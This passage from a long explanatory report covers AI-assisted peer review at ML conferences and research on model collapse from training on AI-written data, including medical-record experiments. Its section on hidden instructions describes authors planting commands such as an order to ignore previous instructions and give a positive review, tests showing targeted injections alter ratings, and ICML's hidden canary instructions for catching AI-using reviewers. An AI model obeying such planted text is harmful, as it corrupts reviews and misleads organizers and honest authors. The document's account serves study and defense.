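| Average of human papers (75 strong, 25 weak) | 6.00 | 6.25 | +0.25 |
| Average of AI-assisted papers (40 strong, 60 weak) | 4.60 | 5.20 | +0.60 |

The first two rows show that AI-assisted reviewers treat AI-assisted and other papers of equal quality identically. The averages in the last two rows make these reviewers look 0.35 points more generous to AI-assisted papers because quality is a confounder, related both to how a paper was written and to how much extra generosity an AI-assisted reviewer shows. Comparing papers of the same quality, or different reviews of the same paper, avoids this problem.

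Sharma and colleagues examined 10,945 papers that had received both AI-assisted and human reviews. Scores from the AI-assisted reviews were higher by 0.34 points for AI-assisted papers and by 0.24 points for human-written ones. The gap between these two differences was about 0.10 points, down from 0.38, and could be due to chance (p = 0.058).

The researchers then used one randomly chosen human review of each paper to measure its quality, and compared the remaining reviews. When the chosen review gave a score of 3 or less, AI-assisted reviews scored the paper 0.4 to 0.5 points higher than human reviews did. For better papers, the gap was almost zero. The paired comparison found no significant difference between AI-assisted and human papers in any of the four quality groups.

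The published counts allow a rough check of this explanation. About 52% of the AI-assisted papers fell into the weakest group, compared with 28% of the human papers. If AI-assisted reviews add 0.45 points to weak papers and nothing to the rest, the expected difference is 0.45 × (0.52 − 0.28), or about 0.11 points. That nearly matches the 0.10-point difference found in the paired comparison. The other 0.28 points of the original gap probably arose because the papers that received AI-assisted reviews differed from those that received human ones.

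Some favoritism could still exist. The middle two quality groups contained only 66 and 65 AI-assisted papers, and a regression comparing different papers within those groups found significant extra leniency of about 0.5 points. The paired result deserves more weight because it compares scores for the same paper. The quality measure is also imperfect because it is one person's score. If human reviewers dislike prose that sounds like AI, they may have put some sound papers in the weakest group because of their style.

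### Whether the two results fit together

The simulation and the Cornell study measured different things. Li and colleagues asked whether model-written papers got higher scores, while Sharma and colleagues asked whether AI-assisted reviews added more to the scores of AI-assisted papers than to those of human-written ones. In the simulation, one model wrote the entire paper and another scored it. In the Cornell data, many of the papers were partly human-written, and a person submitted each score, perhaps after using a model only to expand a few notes.

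Something about the model-written papers must have raised their scores in the simulation, and style is a likely candidate. General leniency can't fully explain the result, because it would narrow the gap between weak and strong papers without ranking the weak ones higher. When Li and colleagues had a model rewrite 40% of the text in human papers while preserving the content, the average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94. This resembles the preference for AI-polished summaries in the resume experiments.

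The most plausible way to reconcile these findings is that models reviewing alone score AI-style prose a few tenths of a point higher, and that people who use models as assistants mostly don't pass this on. The Cornell team's test of models reviewing alone only partly fits this explanation. GPT-4o's scores for ICLR 2025 papers exceeded human reviewers' scores by 2.25 points for AI-assisted papers and 1.62 for human-written papers. But the difference between those two figures vanished among accepted papers, so Sharma and colleagues again attribute it to leniency toward weak papers.

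A decisive test would start with real submissions that report real experiments. A model would rewrite each one, and the authors would confirm that no claim had changed. Organizers would then randomly assign the original and rewritten versions to people working without AI, people working with it, and models working alone. Because every paper would appear in both versions, its quality would cancel out:

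favoritism = (AI reviewer's score for the rewrite − AI reviewer's score for the original) − (the same difference for human reviewers)

The closest test so far is the ICML 2026 experiment, which randomized the rules for reviewers. One policy banned language models, and the other allowed reviewers to use them to understand a paper and polish a review, but not to judge the paper. Kim and colleagues found almost no effect on decisions. Of the papers switched at random to the ban, 27.0% were accepted, compared with 26.5% of those left under the permissive policy. In 940 papers that had reviewers randomized to each policy, the average scores differed by 0.002 points on a six-point scale (95% confidence interval −0.067 to 0.071).

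This result is more reassuring about the policies than about AI assistance, because many reviewers ignored the ban. Pangram classified 48.2% of reviews as human-written among reviewers randomized to the ban and 35.4% among the others, a difference of only 13 percentage points. If the effect on scores came only from that 13% of reviews, an average effect of 0.07 points would mean about 0.55 points in each of them. The experiment can't rule out leniency as large as in the Cornell data. The reported results also don't separate AI-assisted papers from human ones, so they can't show whether AI-assisted reviews favor AI-assisted papers.

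### What compressed scores lose

When GPT-4o reviewed papers alone, it gave nearly all of them a 6 or a 7, whether human reviewers thought they were poor or excellent. Zhu and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini similarly inflated weak papers' scores, even though they gave it sample papers to illustrate each score.

Compressing scores into a narrow range does harm even if the judge is unbiased. Suppose a model's scores average 6.3 for weak papers and 6.7 for strong ones. If it could report those decimals reliably, organizers could rescale the scores to separate the papers. But it has to give whole numbers, so a weak paper gets a 7 about 30% of the time and a strong paper gets one about 70% of the time. When one of each competes for the last place, the strong paper scores higher only 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7). The two tie 42% of the time, and the weak paper scores higher 9% of the time.

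Averaging many reviews would help if their errors were independent, but three reviews from the same model may repeat the same error. Li and colleagues cite *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) on the danger that automated reviewers agree too much. If AI scores fall in a narrower range than human scores, averaging the two also shrinks the differences between papers. If two people each give a weak paper a 3 and a strong paper an 8, the averages are five points apart. Adding an AI review that gives them a 6 and a 7 reduces the gap to 3.7.

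Reviewers who used AI still distinguished good papers from bad ones, though less well than reviewers who didn't. Their scores matched the final decision 73.8% of the time, compared with 77.7% for human reviews. For papers of middling quality, nearly all the mismatches were recommendations to accept papers that the conference rejected.

Newer models may be better at telling stronger papers from weaker ones. In the simulation study, GPT-5.5 correctly predicted the accept-or-reject decision for 80% of the papers in a test set. But the set left out many close calls, because it included only rejected papers with human scores of 1 to 4 and accepted papers with scores of 6 to 9. Some of the published reviews may also have been in GPT-5.5's training data, a risk that led the Cornell team to avoid GPT-5.

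Reviewer models also seem to undervalue certain subjects. Li and colleagues paired papers about the failures or risks of AI with papers that proposed new methods and had the same human score. The three models scored the papers about failures or risks 0.31 to 0.48 points lower. An author who noticed this could describe a failure as an opportunity for improvement, or choose a more positive topic.

AI reviews may still be useful to authors and editors. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, report that AI reviews of journal articles beat unusually good reviews by paid human experts on every measure the researchers could construct. A written review can identify real flaws even if its score is uninformative. But people who rate review quality can reward appearance. At ICML, reviews of papers under the permissive policy were 7% longer, and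 area chairs rated their quality slightly higher. Adjusting for length halved that advantage.

### AI in metareviews

The Cornell team's detector classified about 49% of ICLR's 2025 metareviews as AI-assisted. Among papers with the same average score, level of reviewer disagreement and research area, those with AI-assisted metareviews had about 1.24 times the odds of acceptance (a regression coefficient of 0.214), equivalent to a 55% chance instead of 50%.

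GPT-4o alone had the opposite tendency. Given the reviews of 230 papers, it recommended accepting 44, all of which were among the 107 that the area chairs had accepted. It therefore approved the clear cases and turned down most of the borderline ones. It agreed with the chairs on 72.6% of papers, but a program that rejected every paper would have agreed on 53.5%.

Area chairs therefore don't appear to be simply copying a model's verdict. Sharma and colleagues suggest that chairs may use AI more when they have already decided to accept, because an acceptance mostly requires a summary, while a rejection needs careful reasons. Lenient chairs may also be more inclined to use AI. Either tendency would produce the higher acceptance rate even if AI changed no decisions.

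### Hidden instructions in manuscripts

In 2025, *Nature* reported that authors had hidden commands in their manuscripts, such as an order to ignore all previous instructions and give only a positive review. This is prompt injection, like hidden commands in resumes, and it targets reviewers who hand the paper to a chatbot.

Zhu and colleagues tested such commands on GPT-5-mini with papers from a sample of 1,441 submissions. General requests for a favorable review raised ratings only modestly and left the listed strengths and weaknesses mostly unchanged. Instructions aimed at a specific field of the review form, such as the rating or the weaknesses, could change that field substantially. The blunt commands in the news reports may therefore have been less effective than targeted ones would be.

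Authors can also influence a model without hiding anything. In the simulation study, AI polishing alone raised the scores of human-written papers, and a search for invisible text wouldn't detect the polishing.

In 2026, ICML used the same trick to catch reviewers who broke its no-AI policy. It hid instructions in each paper under the policy, directing any model that read the paper to include two particular phrases in its review. The organizers drew the phrases at random from about 170,000, so a reviewer who didn't use AI was extremely unlikely to include both. Kim and colleagues report that the test caught 398 reviewers who were also authors. As punishment, ICML rejected 497 of their own submissions without further review.

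The test flagged about 1.5% of reviews under the ban, far below the share that Pangram classified as at least partly AI-written. ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* acknowledges that the method is easy to get around and may catch only the most careless reviewers, who upload the paper to an LLM and paste in its answer.

### What conferences now require

ICLR's rules for 2026 had a separate section on hidden prompts. They also required authors and reviewers to disclose any use of a language model and held them responsible for what it wrote. Violations could lead to desk rejection. For 2027, ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers* requires every paper to include a section on AI use. Authors must state, for example, whether AI proposed hypotheses, designed experiments or interpreted results. The policy recommends, but does not require, that they disclose using AI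 to draft the text.

Other venues disagree about whether AI should write papers. FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, banned AI-generated text in 2026 but will allow it in 2027 if authors disclose it, as Jacobs, Gama and colleagues (2026) explain in *Preparing for FAccT 2027*. The NeurIPS position paper track required substantially human writing and desk-rejected 178 submissions, or 18.4%. For another 123, it asked authors to supply a version history showing the paper before and after AI editing, and to demonstrate that the AI had added no new substance. A version history is better evidence than a detector's score because it can show where the ideas came from as well as the wording.

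Conferences also give authors AI feedback before submission. ICLR offered a Google tool for its 2027 papers and did not show reviewers the feedback, according to *Making Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) available to ICLR submitters* (Andreas, Van den Broeck and colleagues, 2026). In an earlier trial at ICML, 31% of responding authors with experimental results said the feedback led them to run new experiments, so it can improve the science as well as the wording. But if reviewers consult similar models, authors who use the tool also learn in advance what criticisms those models will produce.

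ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews* may contain the most useful new rule for reviewers. Anyone who uses AI to write or edit a review must also submit their original, self-written assessment and their exchanges with the model. Senior organizers can read these, but authors can't. A reviewer could break the rule by having a model write the "original" too. But when reviewers comply, organizers can compare the original with the submitted review and see which criticisms the model added, softened or dropped.

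## Training models on text that earlier models wrote

Developers also collect papers, reviews, clinical notes and resumes as training data, and a growing share of this text comes from AI. Whether that harms the next model depends largely on what happens to the older human-written text and whether anyone checks the new text before developers train on it.

### A bell curve fitted to its own samples

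Model collapse can occur without a language model. Suppose a clinic's blood pressure readings follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. A statistician draws *n* readings, fits a bell curve to them, and discards the readings. She then draws *n* values from the fitted curve, fits another curve to those, and repeats the process.

Maximum likelihood, a standard fitting method, picks the curve that makes the sample most probable. It estimates the variance, a measure of spread, as the average squared distance of the values from their own mean. This is slightly too low on average, because a sample lies closer to its own mean than to the true one. The expected estimate is the true variance times (1 − 1/*n*). Every round repeats the loss, so after *t* rounds

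expected variance = original variance × (1 − 1/*n*)^*t*

With *n* = 100, each round removes an average of 1% of the variance, leaving about 37% of the original after 100 rounds. A few runs in which the variance happened to grow raise that average, and half of all runs end with less than about 13%.

Dividing by *n* − 1 instead of *n* removes the bias, so the expected variance stays the same every round. *Context Collapse* (Ott, 2025) proves that the variance still shrinks to zero with probability one if the sample size stays fixed. Each round multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1, but equal percentage gains and losses don't cancel, since a 10% loss followed by a 10% gain leaves 99% of the original variance.

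Larger samples slow the decline. Ott shows that they prevent it only if they grow fast enough for the sum 1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂ + 1/*n*₃ + … to stay finite. Samples of 100, 200, 300 and so on grow too slowly. If the fitting method is biased, samples must grow even faster, according to *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025).

### Why rare cases disappear first

As a bell curve narrows, it loses its extremes much faster than its middle. The table shows this effect when the mean stays the same and the variance falls to 37% of its original value.

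| Distance from the mean, in original standard deviations | Share at the start | Share afterward |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1 | 32% | 10% |
| More than 2 | 4.6% | 0.1% |
| More than 3 | 1 in 370 | 1 in 1.4 million |

Chance also removes rare items that can't be placed on a scale, such as unusual diagnoses. If a model learns the exact frequencies in its training data and writes a new data set of the same size by sampling from them, a diagnosis that appeared once has about a 37% chance of being absent from the new set. Once absent, it can't return. After ten rounds, the chance that it has gone is about 84%. These figures are nearly the same whether the data set has a thousand records or a trillion. A diagnosis that appears 1,000 times at the start is almost certain to survive all ten rounds.

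Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, use the same kind of model to argue that collapse is remote. In it, the expected number of rounds until only one item remains is proportional to the amount of data times its entropy, a measure of variety. Since the world has roughly a quadrillion tokens of public text, they calculate that people could train trillions of models before noticing the onset of total collapse. Items that appear only once could still disappear within a few rounds, and Schaeffer and colleagues expect some rare data to vanish. Neither calculation is a forecast, because real language models generalize instead of copying frequencies.

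### The experiments that named the problem

Shumailov and colleagues introduced the term "model collapse" in a 2023 paper, *The Curse of Recursion*, and followed it with a 2024 article in *Nature*. They distinguished an early stage, in which a model loses information about rare cases, from a late stage, in which it mixes up different parts of the original data and its distribution barely resembles the original.

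In one experiment, researchers trained a small language model, OPT-125M, on Wikipedia text and then repeatedly on its own output. Schaeffer and colleagues recount that the model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts real text, rose at first, then fell and leveled off at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. Later models mostly wrote text that the first model would have given a high probability, but also some that it would never have produced.

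Schaeffer and colleagues argue that this result fits neither of the paper's definitions. They raise a similar objection to the paper's proof that repeatedly fitting a normal distribution makes the expected error keep growing. The variance does shrink, but the error grows because the mean drifts from its true value, not because rare cases disappear.

They mainly object to an assumption in much of the early research that each new model learns only from its predecessor's output. Developers can still use the older text on the internet when they train a new model.

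### Replacing the data or adding to them

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared replacing old data with adding to them. Their mathematical result concerns linear regression, which predicts a number from *d* inputs. The first model learns from *T* real examples whose answers contain random noise with variance σ². It then produces *T* new answers for the same inputs, with fresh noise, and the next model learns from those. Earlier researchers had shown that when each synthetic set replaces the last, the expected error after *n* rounds is

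error = *n* × σ²*d*/(*T* − *d* − 1)

Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved that when each set joins all the earlier data, the error is

error = (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²) × σ²*d*/(*T* − *d* − 1)

The sum in brackets never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. Data from round *i* make up only 1/*i* of the total when they arrive, so their noise moves the fitted model only 1/*i* as much, which becomes 1/*i*² when squared.

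The paper also considers a third case, in which each round discards the old data but generates a synthetic set as large as the accumulated one would have been. The table compares all three cases, with the first model's error set to 1.

| Round | Replace | Replace, with growing synthetic sets | Add to all earlier data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
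| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

Keeping the old data helps much more than using more data, even though the real examples make up only 1% of the total by round 100. Still, a model trained on the real examples alone would have an error of 1. In this setting, synthetic data never improve the model, but they do only limited harm.

The result assumes that the true relationship is linear and never changes, that each round adds the same amount of data, and that the models' answers are wrong only by chance. Ott extends the result to new inputs in every round and finds that the variance in the bell-curve example also settles above zero when the statistician keeps all her samples. Dey and Donoho (2024), in *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse*, point out that statisticians already knew about the first step, where an estimate from synthetic data can have twice the variance of one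 from the original data. This matches the 2 in the table.

*How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (Seddik, Chen and colleagues, 2024) analyzes a simple statistical model of language. In this model, training only on synthetic data always ends in collapse. When developers mix real and synthetic data, they must carefully limit the synthetic share to stay close to the original distribution.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues also trained language models with 9 million to 125 million parameters (adjustable numbers) on short children's stories. Replacing the stories with each model's output increased the next model's error on unseen stories, while adding the output to the stories kept the error the same or lowered it. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so the "real" data were also synthetic.

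The paper's image experiment had less favorable results. When models trained on photographs of faces and a growing stock of generated ones, the error still rose, though far more slowly than when generated images replaced the earlier data. The generated faces continued to vary in major features such as gender, but glasses and accessories no longer seemed to appear. Less common details can therefore disappear even when average error rises only modestly.

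### Strong model collapse

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion, that as little as 1% synthetic data can cause collapse. They too studied regression, but with a single round of training on a mixture of real and synthetic examples. The synthetic answers follow a slightly different rule from the real ones. As the total amount of data grows, the usual sources of error fade away, leaving

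extra error ≈ *p*² × mismatch

Here *p* is the synthetic share, and the mismatch is the average squared difference between the two rules' answers. With unlimited data, the model learns a weighted average of the two rules, which differs from the real rule by *p* times the difference between them. Squaring and averaging this error gives the formula.

Collecting more data in the same proportions can't remove this error, so the claim about 1% is correct. But when 1% of the data are synthetic, the extra error is only one ten-thousandth of the mismatch. It rises to 1% of the mismatch when a tenth of the data are synthetic, and to 25% when half are. Dohmatob and colleagues also find that larger models usually degrade more when the mismatch is substantial, although the pattern can reverse for very large ones.

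The two theorems are compatible because they assume different kinds of error. In the Gerstgrasser setting, models err at random, and larger data sets reduce the error toward zero. In the Dohmatob setting, the synthetic answers are consistently wrong in the same direction, so adding more of them doesn't help. AI-written records probably contain both kinds of error. A misheard drug name may be close to random, but an AI scribe that tends to drop hesitant remarks will do so in every clinic that uses it, and the strong-collapse result is more relevant to that kind of error.

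### What each paper means by "collapse"

| Work | What counts as collapse | When it happens |
|---|---|---|
| Shumailov and colleagues | Losing rare cases and, later, most resemblance to the original data | Repeated training on a predecessor's output |
| Gerstgrasser and colleagues | Error that keeps growing from round to round | When synthetic data replace earlier data |
| Dohmatob and colleagues | Extra error that more data can't remove | With any fixed share of mismatched synthetic data |
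| Ott | Error that grows without limit, or variance that falls to zero | With replacement, though in the bell-curve example fast-growing samples prevent it |

Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers. In one experiment, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth round and then stopped rising. The researchers who ran the experiment called this collapse because the error had increased. Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited similar results from the same paper as evidence that collapse had been avoided, because the error had leveled off.

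Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that catastrophic failure is unlikely, because developers keep old data, filter what they collect and add new human text. They expect models to lose some rare data, but can't say how much or how fast. Schaeffer is an author of both this review and the accumulation paper, so the review is partly a defense of his own work. Its warning about rare data is more convincing because it weakens that defense.

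### Tests with larger models

*Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training* (Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues, 2026) tested self-training on OLMo-2, a family of open models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. In each of three rounds, a model wrote a billion tokens of text and then trained on them. When the models wrote without opening words to continue, the smaller model's average score on six standard tests fell from 59.9 to 58.6, and the larger model's from 65.3 to 63.6. Keeping only text that was more predictable to the model, or only text that was less predictable, didn't produce a gain.

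In a control run, the same amount of text from the models' original training collections improved the smaller model and left the larger one's average about the same, so the training procedure itself didn't cause the decline. The decline also didn't track the measured diversity of the synthetic text, so loss of diversity may not be the main cause of damage in the first few rounds.

In large-scale tests, *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) found that models learned considerably faster from natural text mixed with AI-rephrased text. But textbook-style passages that a model had generated from scratch often made results worse, even when mixed with plenty of natural text.

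An AI scribe's note resembles rephrased text because it starts from a real conversation. A cover letter or insurance request that a model wrote from a few lines is closer to text generated from scratch.

Most experiments on model collapse follow one model and later models trained on its output, but a hospital's archive may contain the output of several vendors' models. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) notes that few researchers have studied the long-term effects of models learning from one another.

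### Finding AI text in a training set

AI's share of the web is harder to measure than its share of a conference's papers, because each paper has a known date and type. Schaeffer and colleagues cite a February 2024 statement by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the company generated about 100 billion words a day. They put ChatGPT's output at about one word in every thousand that humanity produces. That estimate is old, and most of those words probably stayed in private chats. More exact figures exist only for narrow collections, such as the conference reviews described earlier.

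Developers have to assume that a large collection of web pages contains an unknown amount of AI text, according to *SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi and colleagues, 2026). Their tool screens a collection as a whole before training. It measures how varied the vocabulary is, how quickly rare phrases thin out, and how much three small language models disagree about how predictable the text is. The models usually disagree less about AI text. The tool then calculates how much the collection differs from a sample of text written before AI tools became common.

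Clinical notes, legal documents and computer code are naturally repetitive, so a screening tool can mistake them for AI text. With a simple cutoff, the tool raised about four times as many false alarms as intended. A method calibrated separately for each kind of text brought the rate close to the target. A hospital using such a tool would therefore need older notes of the same kind as a reference.

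The experiments were small and used text from small models or templates. In one check, the synthetic text didn't measurably reduce the accuracy of a model trained on it, so Myakala and colleagues couldn't test whether removing it helps. They also found that a developer who removes more than the synthetic portion of the text risks losing useful human writing.

*FORTIFAI* (Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues, 2025) presents a training method that works without labeling documents. Because a model's own text tends to be predictable to it, the method ignores any token to which the model already gives a probability above a cutoff, such as 0.9. Models trained this way tolerated more than 2.3 times as much synthetic data before their performance collapsed.

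The method would also skip some human-written boilerplate, because that is predictable too. This may do little harm, since a model has little left to learn from a phrase it already predicts well. But an AI-written error that the model predicts poorly would pass through the filter.

### Code models that select their own training data

Developers who can't exclude AI text can still choose which of it to use. *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (Song, Cai and Zhao, 2026) tested several ways to choose. Four code-writing models, with about 1 billion to 7 billion parameters, each went through five rounds. In each round, the model wrote programs, a filter selected 5,000 of them, and the model trained on the selection.

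One external filter accepted any program that compiled, meaning Python could read it as valid code. Another rejected short or repetitive programs. The paper calls these "human-style" checks, but no person reviewed the code. In the self-filters, the model kept the quarter of its programs that it scored as most predictable or rated most strongly as "good."

The table gives the percentage of problems solved on two programming tests, HumanEval+ and MBPP+. For each type of filter, it shows the version with the best final HumanEval+ score.

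| Model | Start | No filter | External filter | Self-filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder | 17.1 / 29.4 | 7.3 / 1.9 | 7.9 / 3.4 | 10.4 / 5.8 |
| StarCoder2 | 27.4 / 49.2 | 10.4 / 17.2 | 9.2 / 9.8 | 12.2 / 6.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 37.2 / 58.2 | 4.3 / 8.2 | 9.8 / 12.7 | 12.2 / 7.1 |
| Code Llama | 28.7 / 38.8 | 13.4 / 21.4 | 17.1 / 9.0 | 13.4 / 17.5 |

Every model got much worse under every filter. These scores don't establish Song and colleagues' conclusion that stable training needs external checks. Self-filters produced the best HumanEval+ result for three of the four models, and two models did best on MBPP+ with no filter.

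The external filters were weak. In Qwen2.5-Coder's last round, the compile check raised the share of selected programs that ran from 33.4% to 89.8%, while the self-filter left it at 32.0%. But a program that runs can still give the wrong answer. Making 5% of the training data fresh, verified examples didn't help either. The model kept 18% of its starting score with those examples and 25% without them.

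The paper's theory explains how a self-filter can become useless. Let *p*(*c*) be the probability that the model writes program *c*, and *r*(*c*) the probability that the filter accepts it. The share of *c* in the new training data is

*q*(*c*) = *p*(*c*)*r*(*c*) / Σ *p*(*c*′)*r*(*c*′)

The sum covers every program the model might write. If the filter gives all of them the same *r*, then *r* cancels and *q*(*c*) = *p*(*c*), so the model trains on an unfiltered sample of its own work. Song and colleagues call this a rubber stamp. They report that in the clearest case, the model's ratings of its programs rose while its test scores fell.

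An AI reviewer can still be a good substitute for an external check if the two nearly always agree. Suppose the external check accepts at least half of what the model writes, and the AI reviewer's acceptance probability never differs from it by more than 0.05. A bound that Song and colleagues prove then implies that the two resulting training sets differ in at most about 11% of their content. If the model deteriorates until the external check would accept only a tenth of its output, the bound no longer guarantees any overlap between the training sets, even if the disagreement stays within 0.05.

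### Why leading models have kept improving

Developers of leading models use a lot of synthetic data, yet the models keep improving. These companies don't fully disclose how they train their models, so outsiders can't tell how much each safeguard contributes. But the research suggests why the companies' results differ from those of the collapse experiments.

In programming and mathematics, software can test an answer before a model learns from it, which supplies information the model lacked. If a model writes correct programs 30% of the time, then 30% of its unfiltered training examples are correct. Tests that pass every correct program and 5% of the wrong ones raise this to about 90%. A check that instead lets through 90% of the wrong programs raises it only to 32%, which may be why checking that programs compile did so little in the Song study.

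This kind of selection can also narrow the data. If a model solves a hard problem once in a thousand attempts, few or no solutions to it will reach the training set. Developers can offset this by generating more attempts at hard problems.

Developers can also train a model on text from a more capable one. Song and colleagues mention a small code model, trained on text from GPT-3.5, that solved 50.6% of the problems in the original HumanEval test. This involved one step from teacher to student rather than repeated rounds of training on earlier models' output. Another option is to rephrase human text, which keeps much of the original content.

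Developers also keep adding human text. Meta trained its first three Llama models on 1.4 trillion, 2 trillion and 15 trillion tokens, and Schaeffer and colleagues expect real and synthetic data to continue to accumulate together. Nakamura and colleagues attribute reported gains from self-training to pipelines that people designed to bring in outside knowledge.

### Which safeguards ordinary records lack

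Keeping old data is the easiest safeguard for hospitals and employers to adopt, since their archives already contain records from before AI writing tools. But those records go out of date. The Gerstgrasser proof assumes that the relationship a model learns never changes, whereas new drugs, job titles and billing rules appear only in recent records, where AI text is most common. A study by He et al. has tested what repeated training does to medical data.

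Fresh human text is harder to get. When a clinician corrects two words in an AI draft, the document mixes human and AI text, and the signed version may not show who wrote what. Without that information, a developer can't give human text more weight or check that enough of it remains.

It is also rarely possible to check a record automatically. A program can be tested in seconds, but checking a clinical note requires the recording of the visit, which the hospital may have deleted. Lab results can confirm some statements in the note, and a biopsy, if the patient later has one, can confirm a diagnosis. Verifying most of a resume requires calling a former employer.

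Institutions select records in one sense when they approve some requests and reject others. A developer might then train a writer model only on insurance requests that succeeded. If a judge model decided which requests succeeded, the training set would reflect what that model accepts, which may have little to do with whether the requests were true. In the earlier back-pain example, the request that overstated the patient's therapy would enter the training set, and the next writer model would learn to use the same sentence.

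## Medical records as training data for the next medical models

In experiments published in January 2026, He and colleagues trained medical models on the output of earlier medical models for four rounds. The models lost most of their vocabulary and stopped reporting dangerous findings. But the main experiments gave the later models no human-written text, a much harsher condition than training on a real hospital's archive, which mixes human and AI text.

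### Four rounds without human text

The first model in each experiment learned from real records. It then produced synthetic records, and the next model learned only from those. He and colleagues started every new model from the same pretrained version instead of continuing to train the old one, so that any decline would come from the data.

| What the models produced | Real examples | Model | What it had to work from |
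|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray reports | 216,307 | GPT-2 | No patient information |
| General clinical notes | 790 | GPT-2 | No patient information |
| Eye-clinic notes | 1,000 | Qwen3-8B | No patient information |
| Discharge instructions | 11,830 | GPT-2 Medium | Diagnoses and medication lists |
| Reports on particular X-rays | 9,781 | R2GenGPT | The X-ray |
| X-ray images | 5,534 | An image generator | Nothing |

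GPT-2 is a small model from 2019, with 124 million parameters in its basic version. Qwen3-8B is newer and has 8 billion. In the first three experiments, the models did not write about any particular patient. For the X-ray reports, GPT-2 received only the heading "Findings" and made up the rest.

### Fewer medical terms, and sometimes more words

The general clinical notes give the most complete picture of the decline.

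| Training data | Different words | Different medical terms | Perplexity on real notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real notes | 18,970 | 656 | 17 |
| Synthetic, round 1 | 18,258 | 464 | 81 |
| Synthetic, round 2 | 10,988 | 379 | 214 |
| Synthetic, round 3 | 7,494 | 303 | 440 |
| Synthetic, round 4 | 5,850 | 222 | 787 |

The number of different medical terms fell by 66%, and perplexity rose from 17 to 787 by the fourth round. A perplexity of 17 means the model is about as unsure of the next piece of text as if it were choosing among 17 equally likely options.

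Part of the first drop in medical terms may be due to sample size, since a smaller collection usually contains fewer different terms. Based on the paper's ratio of different words to total words, the real notes contained about 447,000 words, while each synthetic set contained only 260,000 to 290,000. Sample size can't explain the later losses, because the amount of text grew slightly from the first round to the fourth while the number of medical terms fell by 52%.

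A simple quality check could have missed the start of the decline. The first synthetic set used fewer distinct medical terms than the real notes, but medical terms appeared slightly more often, at 2.6 per 100 words instead of 2.4.

In the X-ray reports, vocabulary fell from 12,078 words to about 200. By the fourth round, masses, nodules and fractures had vanished from the sampled reports, while pneumonia, fluid around the lungs and enlarged hearts remained. This is the expected pattern in model collapse, where rare items usually disappear first. The figures for these findings probably reflect mentions rather than diagnoses. In the real reports, fluid appeared in 88% of cases alongside pneumonia, which is more plausible if the count includes phrases such as "no pneumonia or effusion."

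The vocabulary of the eye-clinic notes instead more than tripled, from 11,195 words to 37,456, but terms for types of glaucoma became 78.5% less frequent and terms for procedures 62.9% less frequent. He et al. attribute the growth to irrelevant, nonclinical words. They had also set the model to avoid repeating itself, which may have pushed it toward unusual words. A hospital that tracked only vocabulary size would have concluded that its notes were getting richer.

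Giving the model information about a patient didn't prevent the decline. It received the patient's diagnoses and medication lists for the discharge instructions, but useful phrases such as "take medication" and "follow up" still fell by 85%, from 7.89 to 1.18 per 1,000 words, and stock phrases such as "it was a pleasure" took their place.

### False reassurance with the X-ray in view

R2GenGPT, a model that writes reports from chest X-rays, received the same real X-rays in every round, and only the reports it learned from were synthetic. The share of its reports that were unique fell from 96.2% at the start to 0.9% after four rounds, when the whole set used only 94 different words.

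He and colleagues tracked five serious findings, including a collapsed lung and fluid around the lungs. The average detection rate fell from 80% to 8%. False reassurance, meaning a report of "no acute findings" when the patient had a dangerous condition, rose from 13.3% to 40.3%. The rate of invented findings stayed at about 20%, so the growing danger came from omissions.

The 40.3% figure may understate how often reports missed dangerous conditions. By the fourth round, 95.2% of all reports called the X-ray normal, so nearly every patient with a dangerous condition probably received a reassuring report. The paper doesn't specify the denominator for the 40.3%, but the two figures are consistent if it is a share of all reports and about 42% of patients had such a condition (0.952 × 0.42 ≈ 0.40).

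Some of the paper's other figures conflict. Detection of collapsed lungs falls from 82% to 30% in one analysis but rises from 34.2% to 95.2% in another, perhaps because the second counted the words "no pneumothorax" as a detection. A combined safety score falls from 0.843 to 0.381, a 55% drop that the text reports as 70%. The direction of the main result is clear, but these conflicts make the exact numbers less reliable.

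The image generator's output also became less varied. The share of its X-rays that appeared to show men rose from 53% to 70%, and ages bunched around 60. A diagnostic model trained on those images would have few examples of young adults and too few of women.

### What physicians had to rewrite

Four successive models each wrote discharge summaries for the same 25 cases. Two physicians then edited the 100 summaries until they considered them clinically acceptable, without knowing which model had written which summary.

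Physicians had to change 56.8% of the text even when the model had learned from real summaries. One round of training on synthetic text raised this to 65.4%. The average for the next two models was 87.6%, and physicians kept less than 22% of what those models wrote, so a doctor would probably do better to write the summary from scratch.

The starting figure suggests that the experiment began with a much weaker model than hospitals use. In the University of California, Davis, pilot described earlier, physicians changed a median of 9% of the words in a commercial scribe's drafts. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because one counts characters and the other words, and a discharge summary is harder to write than a visit note, but the gap between them is very large.

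He and colleagues conclude that informal human review can't be relied on, because fluent text gets past busy readers. Their own test doesn't support this, since it included no readers under time pressure and the physicians rewrote most of the bad text. Studies of dictated notes and AI-drafted messages, in which reviewers missed important errors, are better evidence for the conclusion.

### Real data, more data and filtered data

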